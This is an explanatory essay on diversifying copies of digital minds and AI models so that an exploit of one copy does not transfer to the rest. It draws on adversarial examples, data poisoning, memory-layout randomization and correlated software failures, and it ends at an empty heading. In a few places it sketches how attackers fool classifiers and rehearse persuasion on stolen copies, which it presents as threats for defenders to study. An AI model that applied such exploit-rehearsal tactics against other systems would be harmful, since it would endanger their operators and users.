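# Deliberate diversification of copied minds as a defense against shared vulnerabilities

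## Copied minds and the weaknesses they share

Anyone who has a mind stored as software can copy it a million times, and each copy has the weaknesses of the original. An input or argument that turns one copy against its own aims will probably turn the others too. Deliberate diversification is a proposed defense that makes the copies differ, so that whatever breaks one of them fails on most of the rest. Computer security has done this with ordinary programs for decades, for instance by loading them at random places in memory, and machine-learning researchers have tried versions of it on image classifiers since at least 2017. Hardly anyone has proposed it for minds, so most of the evidence about whether it would work comes from programs and present neural networks, and some of that evidence may well not apply to minds.

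### Emulations and trained AI systems

A digital mind is any mind that runs as software. One kind, an emulation, would be made by scanning a particular human brain and simulating it closely enough that the simulation behaves as the person would. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), a book-length forecast of an economy run by emulations, describes an emulation as having the mental habits and style of the human it was copied from. Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* gives the example of a simulation of you, with a virtual inbox, that reacts to its email just as you would.

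The other route is training. A modern AI system is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on a huge set of stored numbers called parameters, or weights. These typically start out random. During training, a program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to shrink the gap. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller body of data, usually to fit the network for a particular job. People dispute whether any such system has a mind in the morally interesting sense. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, allow that digital minds might already exist "to a very limited extent". The dispute is mostly irrelevant to shared weaknesses, because an attacker can fool a network whether or not it has experiences.

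Either way, the mind ends up as stored data. The template is the stored mind from which copies are made, and a copy is one running instance of it. A variant is a version of the template that somebody has deliberately changed, and it may have copies of its own. An emulation would also have parameters, the numbers that describe its simulated connections, so methods invented for neural networks could at least be tried on it.

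### Many copies of few templates

Shared weaknesses would matter less if every digital mind had its own template, but copying one template is more economical than making many. Exact reproduction is one of the most basic features of software, as Shulman and Bostrom note, while producing a good template is expensive. According to *Replication Ethics* (2017), scanning one brain and copying the emulation N times would take fewer resources than scanning N brains. Selection narrows the range of templates further. Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one original human.

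Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) argues that an employer could train thousands or millions of copies of an emulation in different ways, keep the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. A state could copy one saved mind billions of times to staff its army, bureaucracy and police. Hanson's blog post in reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, rejects much of this argument but accepts that the workers in some range of tasks would all be copies of one intensely trained emulation. Both writers therefore predict something close to a monoculture (a population whose members share a design and therefore its faults) within one occupation or police force, but not worldwide, since a thousand clans of copies would still have a thousand templates.

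AI systems are already routinely copied. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, lists cheap duplication among the reasons the number of digital minds might grow fast, and offers ChatGPT as a comparison. ChatGPT's servers start and stop instances of a model as demand rises and falls, and all instances of one version run on the same parameters. The instances differ in the text they process, which consists of their instructions and the conversation so far. A message that gets one instance to ignore its rules therefore has a good chance of working on the others.

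### What an exploit of a mind could be

An exploit is an input, an argument or a piece of training data that makes a mind act against its own aims or those of its operators. The best-studied kind is the crafted input. Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, describe how small stickers on the road could fool a Tesla lane detector into directing the car into the opposite lane. A human driver would hardly notice the stickers.

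A persuasive argument could also exploit a mind that reasons. A fraudster who tuned a pitch until it worked on one particular person could then use it on an organization staffed by ten thousand copies of that person. If the argument is sound and the copies are right to accept it, there is no exploit, and a defense that blocked it would do harm. Poisoned training data acts earlier, while the mind is learning. An attacker plants examples in the training material that later make the mind misbehave in a way the attacker chose. If the template from which the copies are made learns from those examples, every copy starts with the same flaw.

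Identical copies respond alike because a computation with the same parameters, internal state and input gives the same output. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) state in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* that an attack that works on one copy of an image classifier always works on every identical copy. Many AI systems choose each word by a weighted random draw, so their copies may give different answers to the same input, even though each has the same chance of giving a bad one. This variation offers little protection because an attacker can try again.

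The other qualification is that copies' internal states diverge over time. In Hanson's account, a new emulation starts with exactly the memories and habits of the one it came from, then changes as it has its own experiences. It is hard to say how much protection this divergence gives. Shulman's scheme would remove most of that protection, because it replaces each copy after a short period of work with a fresh one from the same saved state to stop values from drifting.

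Copying also lets an attacker practice on a copy of the target. Zhang and colleagues imagine a malicious customer who owns a self-driving car. Finding an input that fools the car, such as a doctored road sign, might take some 10,000 trials. Nobody could run that many on a stranger's vehicle, but the customer can run them at home on an identical one, then leave the sign where the stranger will pass.

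The equivalent for emulations would be worse. Shulman wants keepers to put copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations until their loyalties are clear. Karnofsky suggests that digital people could have copies of themselves hear the same argument from different speakers, to expose their own biases. Both uses are benign, but a thief with a stolen copy could run the same experiments to find which speaker and wording persuade it, resetting the copy after every failure so that it never grows suspicious. Hanson expects most emulations to fear mind-theft because of torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments. This kind of rehearsal is another reason to fear it, since the thief could use what worked on the stolen copy against every other copy of that mind.

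### Faults that nobody planted

Copies can also fail together without an attacker. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a report on groups of AI agents built on language models, warns that several agents may fail at the same time on the same inputs, and puts the risk highest where all of them run on the same base model. This can happen even if the agents do not influence one another. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer based on that report, gives both a hostile prompt and an odd but innocent case as examples of triggers. In both cases the agents confidently agree with each other, so an overseer who treats agreement as a sign of correctness will not notice the failure. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar failure without an attacker in software development, where one model writes, guards and tests the code and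 tends to miss the same flaws at all three stages.

Variation has to do more to protect against attackers than against innocent faults. An innocent fault appears only when the triggering case happens to arise, and if even a few variants respond differently, their disagreement can alert somebody. An attacker searches for the triggering case, repeats it at will, and can adapt once the defense is known. So a population might be varied enough to catch its own honest mistakes and still be easy to attack for someone who has studied several of its members. Evidence that variants make different ordinary errors is encouraging, but it doesn't settle whether they resist attack.

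### The proposal and its forms

An operator could also vary the copies' parameters directly. *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018) proposes adding a small random number to each weight of a trained network. This takes almost no computation, so the operator could even draw a new variant for every query. An attacker who knows one variant perfectly may then still face a different one.

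The differences between copies could also come from training. *What's in the box?!* (2021) trains networks to do the same job in such a way that attacks on one carry over poorly to the others, then deploys them at random. An attacker can still break any single network, but the damage should ideally be limited to that one. In Song and colleagues' design, each device adds random noise to the factory model's parameters, retrains the resulting versions locally, and keeps them secret. The outcome of the random draws serves as the key. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

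A third option is to randomize the mind's input and leave the mind unchanged. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) randomly resizes and pads each image before the network processes it. Accuracy on ordinary images barely fell, and attacks refined over many steps against the network without randomization had almost no effect. This was an easy test, though, because the attackers did not know about the randomization.

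*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests a much easier response to the danger that a few AI systems will write or defend most software. Instructing those systems to vary what they do might, on this view, be enough. That could plausibly diversify what they produce, but it seems less likely to protect the systems themselves, because an exploit of the underlying model may work under many different instructions.

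Whichever form it takes, the proposal works only if some intermediate amount of change stops exploits from transferring and still leaves the mind useful. The transfer rate is the probability that an exploit that works on one variant also works on another. Usefulness is how well a variant still does the work for which people copied the template. Without any change, usefulness is intact but the transfer rate is essentially 100%. With enough noise, no exploit transfers, because the variant can no longer do what anyone wants, including the attacker.

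Diversifying copies of an image classifier seems to reduce how often an attack on one also works on another. Song and colleagues found that attacks built against the original network still misled new ones with a probability of 7% to 17%. Zhang and colleagues ran a test on pictures of traffic signs, using a single method of attack, in which 6.5% of attacks carried over between networks trained separately with different random choices. Rewriting the parameters directly cut this to 0.5% while accuracy stayed high. The rewriting plants decoy weak points in different places in each copy to draw in the attacker's search. It may leave the template's original weak points in place, so the 0.5% figure applies to an attacker whose search is drawn to the decoys.

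*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures how hard it is to break a whole group of models, which a rate for pairs of variants does not measure. Its score is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together compromise a chosen share of the group, divided by the size of the group. For example, if the group has 20 models and the target is 85%, the attacker must compromise 17 of them. If the models are identical and one attack breaks them all, the score is 1/20, or 0.05. If each attack breaks only one model, the attacker needs 17 attacks and the score is 17/20, or 0.85.

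In experiments with networks that read handwritten digits, a group with varied designs and training scored clearly higher than a group that differed only in its random starting values. The varied group was also slightly more accurate (99.2% against 98.0%), so diversity did not reduce accuracy in this simple task. Training 20 varied networks on images labeled by one teacher network substantially reduced the number of attacks needed to reach 85%. Attacks on single networks still succeeded about as often as before, so testing each network by itself would have missed the change.

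There may be less room to vary minds than classifiers. Varying the basic design helped in the digit experiment, but someone who wants copies of one particular person can hardly do that. Hanson assumes that brains will remain so poorly understood that only a limited set of tweaks is usable, and Shulman expects most experimental alterations to leave an emulation impaired or mentally ill. Neither has data, since there are no emulations to test. Still, both guesses suggest that altering a copied brain might make it useless well before exploits stop transferring to it from other copies.

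### Where the idea appears

The literature on emulations mostly favors uniform copies over diversified ones. Shulman values uniformity because the copies' keepers can test one and then trust the others. *Shulman On Superorgs* objects to relying on a single version, but its reason is that copies adapted to different tasks would do them better and innovate more. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) comes closer to the subject. It ties the risks of emulation to the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security, with stolen computing time as a central worry.

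The closest thing to a direct statement about varying an emulation's copies is a forum comment from a discussion of democracy among uploads (another word for emulations), where one person could win elections by copying himself. A suggested remedy was to give less weight to voters who closely resemble other voters. The comment describes how such a person could get around this by keeping his important traits fixed and randomizing unimportant ones, such as his favorite color, which would make his movement more diverse without risking its goals. This method is meant to evade a safeguard, and it probably would not also protect the copies from attack, since a new favorite color is unlikely to change which arguments a person falls for. If that susceptibility lies in values and habits of reasoning, a defense would have to vary the traits that this method keeps fixed.

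*Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) warned that there is often only one "best" model for a given body of data, and that a military monoculture of such models would be a predictable single point of failure. It recommended that armed forces develop diverse models and rebuild them regularly in case an enemy captures one. Zhang and colleagues come closest to the proposal as it would apply to minds, because they ask whether the owner of one template can quickly make many differing copies. They wanted to improve on methods that train networks jointly to fail in different ways, which had produced sets of two and six networks.

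## How computer security makes copies of a program differ

Each time a program starts, the operating system places its parts at random locations in memory, so copies run from the same stored program have different layouts but do the same thing. This method, called address-space layout randomization, is probably the most widely used form of deliberate diversification. It is also the easiest to reason about, because one can count the possible layouts.

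### What an attacker has to know

A computer's memory is a row of numbered cells, and a cell's number is its address. Some programs copy incoming data into memory without checking that it fits. If a message is too long, the excess overwrites whatever lies next to the space reserved for it, which may include the address of the code that the program will run next. An attacker who writes such a message can then choose which code runs, but must know the address of something useful, such as the library function that runs system commands. Unless addresses are randomized, that function often has the same address in every copy of the program, so an attacker can find the address in their own copy and use it to attack others.

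Randomizing a program's memory layout keeps an attacker from knowing which address to use. PaX, an early implementation for Linux, treats a program's memory as three areas: one for the program's own code and data, one mainly for shared libraries and working data, and the stack, which holds short-lived data. When the program starts, PaX shifts each whole area by its own random amount. The program still works because the system adjusts the program's references to match the new layout. But the attacker's message still contains the old address, which now probably points to an empty region or into the middle of something unrelated, and the program crashes.

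Each random bit doubles the number of layouts, so n bits give 2^n of them. On a 32-bit machine, PaX randomizes 16 of the 32 bits in the address of the area that holds the libraries, which gives 65,536 layouts. It can't randomize the last 12 bits, which give a position within a page (the fixed-size block in which the system hands out memory), and it leaves the top 4 alone so that programs can still get large unbroken stretches of memory. An exploit made for one copy works on another with probability 1/65,536, a transfer rate of about 0.0015%. A worm (a program that spreads itself from machine to machine) that tried once on each of a million machines would take over about 15 of them.

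### Guessing and leaking the layout

An attacker who wants one particular machine can keep guessing its layout. If there are N equally likely layouts and the target never changes its own, an attacker who never repeats a guess needs (N + 1)/2 guesses on average, because the right layout is equally likely to come up at any point. With 16 bits of randomness, that is about 32,768 guesses. If the target draws a new layout after every guess, the attacker can't rule anything out, so each guess succeeds with probability 1/N and the average rises to N, or 65,536. With 40 bits, the two averages are about 550 billion and 1.1 trillion.

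In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) tested a guessing attack on Apache, a widely used web server, with its memory addresses randomized by PaX. They added a flaw to the server, modeled on a real one. Whenever a wrong guess crashed the process handling the connection, Apache started a replacement with the same memory layout, so the attacker could rule out that guess. Over ten trials, the attack took 29 to 810 seconds, with an average of 216. They concluded that the only benefit of this kind of randomization on 32-bit machines was to slow worms down slightly.

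Brad, a critic on a security mailing list, objected in *On the Effectiveness of Address Space Randomization* that the test conditions were unrealistically good for the attacker, particularly because the server accepted 150 connections at once. That was Apache's default setting, though other servers may well accept fewer. Even if guessing were ten times slower, a successful attack would take only 36 minutes on average.

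Crashes warn the defender, but it is hard to know how to respond. If the server shuts down after a single crash, anybody who can crash it can take the site offline. If it shuts down only after ten crashes in a minute, the attacker can make nine guesses a minute, as Shacham and colleagues point out, and would need about two and a half days on average to guess correctly.

Extra bits help far more. At the speed of the Apache test, guessing 20 bits would take about an hour on average, and guessing 40 bits would take more than a century. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit machines to have at least 40 bits available for randomization. They ruled out guessing over a network as a threat to these machines because someone would probably notice such a long attack.

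PaX shifts each area of memory as a block, so distances within the block stay the same. If a second flaw reveals the address of one library function, the attacker can work out the shift and every other address in that area, and no longer has to guess among 65,536 possibilities. Shuffling the functions within a library would limit what one leaked address reveals, but it wouldn't make any one function's address harder to guess.

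All the major operating systems for PCs and phones now randomize memory addresses, and most of these devices have 64-bit processors. The systems don't always use as many as 40 random bits, but guessing an address is much harder than it was in 2004, and serious attacks usually begin with a leak that reveals one.

### Randomized instructions and moving targets

In *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) drew on the idea that diversity makes biological populations robust, and proposed randomizing programs without changing their specified behavior. To demonstrate this, they varied the amount of memory a program sets aside for a function's temporary data, which was enough to disrupt a simple overflow attack.

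Instruction-set randomization applies the same idea to the code itself. The system scrambles a program's instructions with a secret key when it loads them, and unscrambles each one just before running it. Code that an attacker injects was never scrambled, so unscrambling turns it into nonsense. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), a report on a workshop held for the US Air Force, states that attacks on automatically diversified software typically stop after two to four instructions. But scrambling doesn't stop an attacker who reuses code already in the program, as in the attack on Apache, because that code unscrambles correctly.

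Moving-target defense repeatedly changes the layout or some other hidden detail. Against guessing, it is at best twice as strong as a single shuffle. A new layout after every guess raises the expected number of guesses from 32,768 to 65,536, which is equivalent to adding one bit of randomness. It helps much more against leaks, since a leaked address is useless after the next change. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, a book chapter, points out that a moving target needs a large number of variants, and it focuses on variants that software can generate automatically. Song and colleagues borrowed the name "moving-target defense" for their networks with secret noise.

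These methods all need a secret, but the design in *N-Variant Systems*, by Cox, Evans and colleagues, does not. It runs several variants of a program on the same input and checks for any difference in how they behave. For example, one variant might use only the lower half of memory and another only the upper half. No single address is then valid in both, so an attack that depends on an address can take over one variant only by making the other fail, which the system detects. This works even if the attacker knows everything about both variants. However, the program has to run at least twice, and somebody has to build variants that no single input can compromise together.

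### Programs that different people wrote

Changing a program's layout can't fix a mistake in its logic, such as a missing password check. N-version programming tries to handle such mistakes by having several people or teams write the same program separately, running all the versions, and taking the majority's answer. If each version fails on one in a thousand inputs and the failures are independent, two particular versions fail together on only one in a million.

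Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

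The programs were individually very good: six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of tests. Assuming the versions failed independently, Knight and Leveson used each version's failure rate to calculate the chance that no version fails on a given test, P0, and the chance that exactly one does, P1. The chance that two or more fail is then 1 − P0 − P1. With their published rates, this comes to about 126 tests in a million. Two or more versions actually failed together on 1,255 tests, roughly ten times as many, and eight versions failed together on two tests.

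About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which fails in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, and that people working separately make mistakes in the same parts.

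The result upset supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and three of Avizienis's former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that Knight and Leveson had studied a casual classroom exercise with too little testing and no proper development rules. They pointed out that in a six-version experiment at UCLA, there was only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

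About 1990, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested for independence. They also argued that the 64-page UCLA specification had fixed so much of the design that the versions were hardly diverse. Their best evidence was a NASA study of 20 versions, which Kelly took part in and which used a development method close to UCLA's. That study also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently.

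Knight and Leveson seem to have won the statistical argument. They claimed only that the gain from writing several versions could be much smaller than the independence formula predicts, not that the practice was useless, and they said that their result might not extend to other programs. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli add that experiments can't establish independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need.

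*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI programmers. It gave their specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, AI model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200-test screen. Two or more of these failed together on 429 cases in a million, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Programs in different languages and from different companies' agents made the same geometrical mistake about the smallest circle that encloses three points.

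Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases for single versions to 131 for majorities of three. The worst single version failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 for the worst trio. Voting got rid of the worst individual failures but left many that several programs shared. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found something similar on 224 programming problems. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and groups from a single model achieved less than 30%. Copied minds are closer to the single-model case because they all start from one template.

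Knight and Leveson drew their million test cases at random, whereas an attacker trying to defeat their 27 versions would look for the two cases that made eight of them fail. However, none of the million cases made a majority of the versions fail.

### The software monoculture debate

In 2003 most of the world's PCs ran Windows, and worms had recently spread through them very quickly. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) blamed the lack of variety. They argued that worms such as Slammer needed almost no guesswork about their targets, because nearly all computers had the same vulnerabilities. Spare machines protect against random breakdowns but not against an attack that can reach all of them. Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry.

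Microsoft's chief security strategist, Scott Charney, debated Geer the next year. CITP's *Monoculture Debate*, a blog post from a Princeton research center, summarizes the exchange. Charney said that attackers faced with two systems would learn to attack both. He added that they might not need to, since Slammer had caused great disruption by infecting less than 0.2% of machines. The post agrees with Geer about the danger and with Charney about the remedy. That seems fair to the 50% cap, which would leave an attacker with only two systems to break, whereas even the weak 32-bit shuffle creates 65,536 layouts.

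Other critics thought that variety would make security worse. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) asks whether a company's staff could secure eight different web servers and five databases better than one of each. Skilled staff are scarce and have limited time to keep up with new bugs and patches. Bruce Schneier, who had signed the 2003 report, later accepted much of this. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he says that one operating system locked down by experts is far safer than two run by people who know them less well. Computers with the same operating system also differ in their firewalls, settings and patches more than the 2003 argument allowed. The Storm worm reached at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims.

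Schneier also points out that a varied network has more ways in, because an attacker can pick whichever component is weakest. Variety helps if the attacker has to take over most of the machines, but it hurts if any one is enough. The same would be true of copied minds. If every copy holds the password to the same vault, making the copies different lets a thief target whichever one is most vulnerable.

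The Air Force workshop found a way to get some of the benefits of both uniformity and diversity. The Air Force was about to put virtually the same software on all its new desktop computers. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider wrote the workshop's report. Schneider separates attacks on how administrators set up a machine from attacks on flaws in the software itself. Using one carefully prepared setup defends against attacks of the first kind, because experts can get it right once for every machine. It makes attacks on software flaws more dangerous, so the report recommends automatic diversity, such as address randomization, to defend against them. The argument assumes that bad setups are currently the bigger problem, but the participants had no data on whether they are. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, defend the same combination.

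By then, Microsoft had also chosen this combination. When it announced in 2006 that Windows Vista would include this kind of diversity, Geer felt "total vindication", according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Both sides had some reason to be pleased, because almost everybody kept the same operating system but each machine got its own layout.

### Where the comparison with minds breaks

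The equivalent for minds would be one well-tested template whose copies differ only in ways that don't affect their work. Shulman's keepers could then test one emulation and trust the rest, without risking all of them to a single exploit. Address randomization makes this possible for programs because it has three properties, but changing a mind's parameters doesn't guarantee any of them.

Shuffling memory addresses breaks an exploit that contains a fixed address but does not affect a correct program, which behaves the same wherever it sits in memory. A neural network can be shuffled harmlessly too, by renumbering the units within a layer and moving their connections with them. But this would not protect the network against a doctored road sign, which fools it through the same computation that the shuffle preserves. A fraudster's pitch presumably works on a person in the same way. To defend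 a mind against such exploits, a change has to alter how it responds to at least some inputs, and there is no specification of which responses may safely change. Knight and Leveson's programs, which failed together more often than they would have by chance, may therefore be a better guide to varied minds than shuffled addresses are.

Address randomization also depends on a secret of known size. If the layout has 16 secret bits, an attacker has one chance in 65,536 of guessing it, and the designer can add bits to lower those odds. Random noise in a mind's parameters could contain millions of secret bits and still give poor protection, because the attacker may not need to know any of them. Song and colleagues kept their noise secret, and some attacks on the original network still misled the new ones. The secretless design avoids this problem only if its builders can show that no input compromises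 all the variants, and nobody knows how to show that for minds.

Finally, a wrong guess at an address usually crashes the program, which limits the damage and leaves evidence. A mind that rejects a bad argument keeps running, so the fraudster can try another variant. An exploit that partly works may be worse, since it could shift a mind's judgment slightly without anyone noticing. Minds may have an advantage over crashed programs if a copy recognizes an attempted fraud, because it could describe the attempt to the others. They would still have to believe the warning.

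## The arithmetic of how much variation is enough

A designer can calculate the transfer rate for programs with shuffled addresses in advance from the number of layouts, but would have to measure it for varied minds. Simple arithmetic can still show how much protection a given transfer rate would provide. No published model seems to exist for copied minds, so the one below is a made-up illustration based partly on research on software failures.

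### How far one exploit reaches

Suppose an owner divides a population of copies into k equal groups and gives each group its own variant. An attacker then builds an exploit against one variant. It works on that variant's whole group, which is 1/k of the population, and on each other group with probability t, the transfer rate. On average, it reaches this share of the population:

1/k + (1 − 1/k)t

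With 100 variants and a transfer rate of 0.35, the exploit reaches about 36% of the copies (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.35). With a transfer rate of 0.01, it reaches about 2%.

Adding variants can't bring the share of copies an exploit reaches below the transfer rate, t. If t is 0.35, an exploit reaches 41.5% of the copies with ten variants, 36% with a hundred, and 35% with a million. An owner who already has a few dozen variants would gain much more from making them more different than from adding more.

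An attacker may also have several exploits. If each one reaches a random 36% of the population, five together reach about 89%. If each reaches only 2%, the attacker needs 35 to reach half. Real exploits would probably overlap more than random ones because some variants are weaker than others, so the attacker would need a few more.

### The average loss stays the same

Making variants different doesn't make any one of them harder to break. Suppose a new attack breaks each of k variants with probability p, independently of the others. The expected share of the population that falls is p, however many variants there are. Adding variants makes it less likely that all of them fall, which has probability p^k, and more likely that at least one does, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

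Suppose each copy has a 5% chance of being lost. If all the copies are identical, there is a 5% chance of losing every one and a 95% chance of losing none. With 20 independent variants, the chance of losing them all is about 1 in 10^26, but the chance of losing at least one is 64%.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm a single compromised copy can do. If every copy knows the same secret, one leak is a disaster, and a varied population is about 13 times as likely to leak as a uniform one. If the copies are a workforce, the owner can probably cope with losing one in twenty for a day, and it is a disaster only if most or all of them fail at once.

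An owner can make single failures less dangerous by requiring several different variants to approve anything irreversible. With the 20 variants, the owner needs to require at least four approvals to bring the attacker's chance of success below the 5% for identical copies. The attacker has a 26% chance of controlling enough variants if two approvals are required, 7.5% if three are required, and 1.6% if four are required.

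### Variants that fall together

These figures are for variants that fall independently, but variants of one template probably won't. Let ρ be the correlation between any two variants. It is 0 if knowing whether one falls doesn't help predict whether the other will, and 1 if they always fall or survive together.

To see what correlation does, count each fallen variant as 1 and each survivor as 0. Each variant then has variance p(1 − p), and each pair has covariance ρp(1 − p). The share that falls is the average of these ones and zeros, so its variance is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

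p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

If n variants were fully independent, the variance would be p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent variants:

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, derive the same formula for repeated answers from a language model. With 20 variants and a correlation of 0.3, n is 20/6.7, or about 3. Adding more variants can't raise n above 1/ρ, which is 3.3 here. Current AI models can be more correlated than that. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models as judges and found that they were worth 2.18 independent ones. Rerunning one model helps even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

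The table below compares identical copies with 20 variants, again with p = 0.05. The last column uses the beta-binomial model, which Yu and colleagues also use. In this model, each attack's probability of success is drawn from a beta distribution, and the attack then succeeds against each variant independently with that probability.

| | Identical copies | 20 independent variants | 20 variants with correlation 0.3 |
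|---|---|---|---|
| Average share that falls | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that at least one variant falls | 5% | 64% | 25% |
| Chance that more than half fall | 5% | about 1 in 2 billion | 1.9% |
| Chance that all fall | 5% | about 1 in 10^26 | about 1 in 5,600 |

Correlation makes a single leak less likely and a general failure much more likely. The effective number of variants can also understate the risk, because it matches only the variance. Three fully independent variants would lose a majority 0.7% of the time, compared with 1.9% for the correlated twenty.

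*Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model* predicts that when hosts and parasites both have little genetic diversity, the parasites' success will vary widely, because either most hosts in a population will be susceptible or most will be resistant.

The transfer rate t is the chance that a second variant falls if the first has, and it can be calculated from the correlation ρ. If each variant falls with probability p, the chance that two particular variants both fall is p² + ρp(1 − p). Dividing by p gives t = p + (1 − p)ρ. When p is small, t and ρ are nearly equal, so variants with a transfer rate of 0.35 are worth no more than about three independent ones, however many there are.

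### Attacks that are hard for every variant

Even variants that share nothing but their task will tend to fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why, a year before Knight and Leveson published their experiment. Their model treats a program as a random pick from all the programs that people might write for a job. Let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on input x. Two programs picked separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

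E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability that programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much inputs vary in difficulty. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if their programmers never met.

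Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give a toy example with four possible programs and five inputs. A randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0058. If failures were independent, the chance that two such programs both fail would be 0.0000336, but it is 0.0037, about 110 times as high. The transfer rate, the chance that the second program fails given that the first does, is 0.0037/0.0058, or 64%.

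Eckhardt and Lee also worked out how this affects majority voting, using invented figures for how hard the inputs are. In one case, every program handles the same 99% of inputs correctly, and the worst input defeats a tenth of the programs. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, although five would be enough if the programs failed independently. If some inputs defeat more than half of all possible programs, adding programs brings the failure rate toward the frequency of those inputs, not toward zero. A smaller group can do better than that limit. In another of their examples, seven programs failed less often than any larger number.

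An attacker makes this worse by searching for the input with the highest θ, whereas Eckhardt and Lee average over the inputs that arise in normal use. Even if a population of variants has a low average transfer rate, there could still be an input that breaks 60% of them.

Making the variants by different methods can reduce the overlap. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, gave each method its own difficulty function, θA and θB. The chance that two programs, one from each method, fail on the same input is then E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB). The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one method's programs tend to be easy for the other's, in which case the two programs fail together less often than if their failures were independent. For copied minds, this favors making some variants with parameter noise and others with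 varied training, for example, over making them all with noise. If the system works as long as one program does, and the methods are otherwise equally good, spreading the programs evenly across the methods is best. No such general rule holds for two-out-of-three voting. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could currently justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system.

### Exploits that spread

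Some exploits could pass from one copy to another, as when a copy that has accepted a bad argument repeats it to its colleagues. Epidemiologists describe spread with a reproduction number, the average number of others that each case infects early in an outbreak. If it is below 1, the outbreak dies out. Suppose that each fallen copy would convert R others in a population of identical copies. If copies meet at random, variation reduces this to

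R × [1/k + (1 − 1/k)t]

If R = 5, the expression in brackets has to be below 0.2. That requires a transfer rate below about 0.19 with 100 variants, or 0.11 with ten. Five variants can't stop the spread even if nothing transfers between them, because each fallen copy would still convert one other copy of its own variant. The transfer rates of 0.07 to 0.17 that Song and colleagues measured for image classifiers would be low enough with 100 variants. But copies that exchange messages quickly might have a much higher R. At R = 50, the limit with 100 variants is about 0.01.

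The average transfer rate can also mislead. Suppose one exploit in ten works on every variant and the other nine work only on the variant they were built for. The transfer rate is then 0.1, and with 100 variants the formula gives a safe-looking average reproduction number of 0.55, but one exploit in ten still spreads through the whole population with a reproduction number of 5. An owner would need to know how widely the worst exploits work, which is again the highest θ.

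The evidence from biology is encouraging but uneven. Gibson and Nguyen (2020) combined 102 studies in *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?* and found that genetic diversity protects host populations, though how much varied considerably. According to *A Conceptual Disease Cycle Model*, their result for the size of epidemics was not statistically significant.

### Attackers who pick the weakest variant

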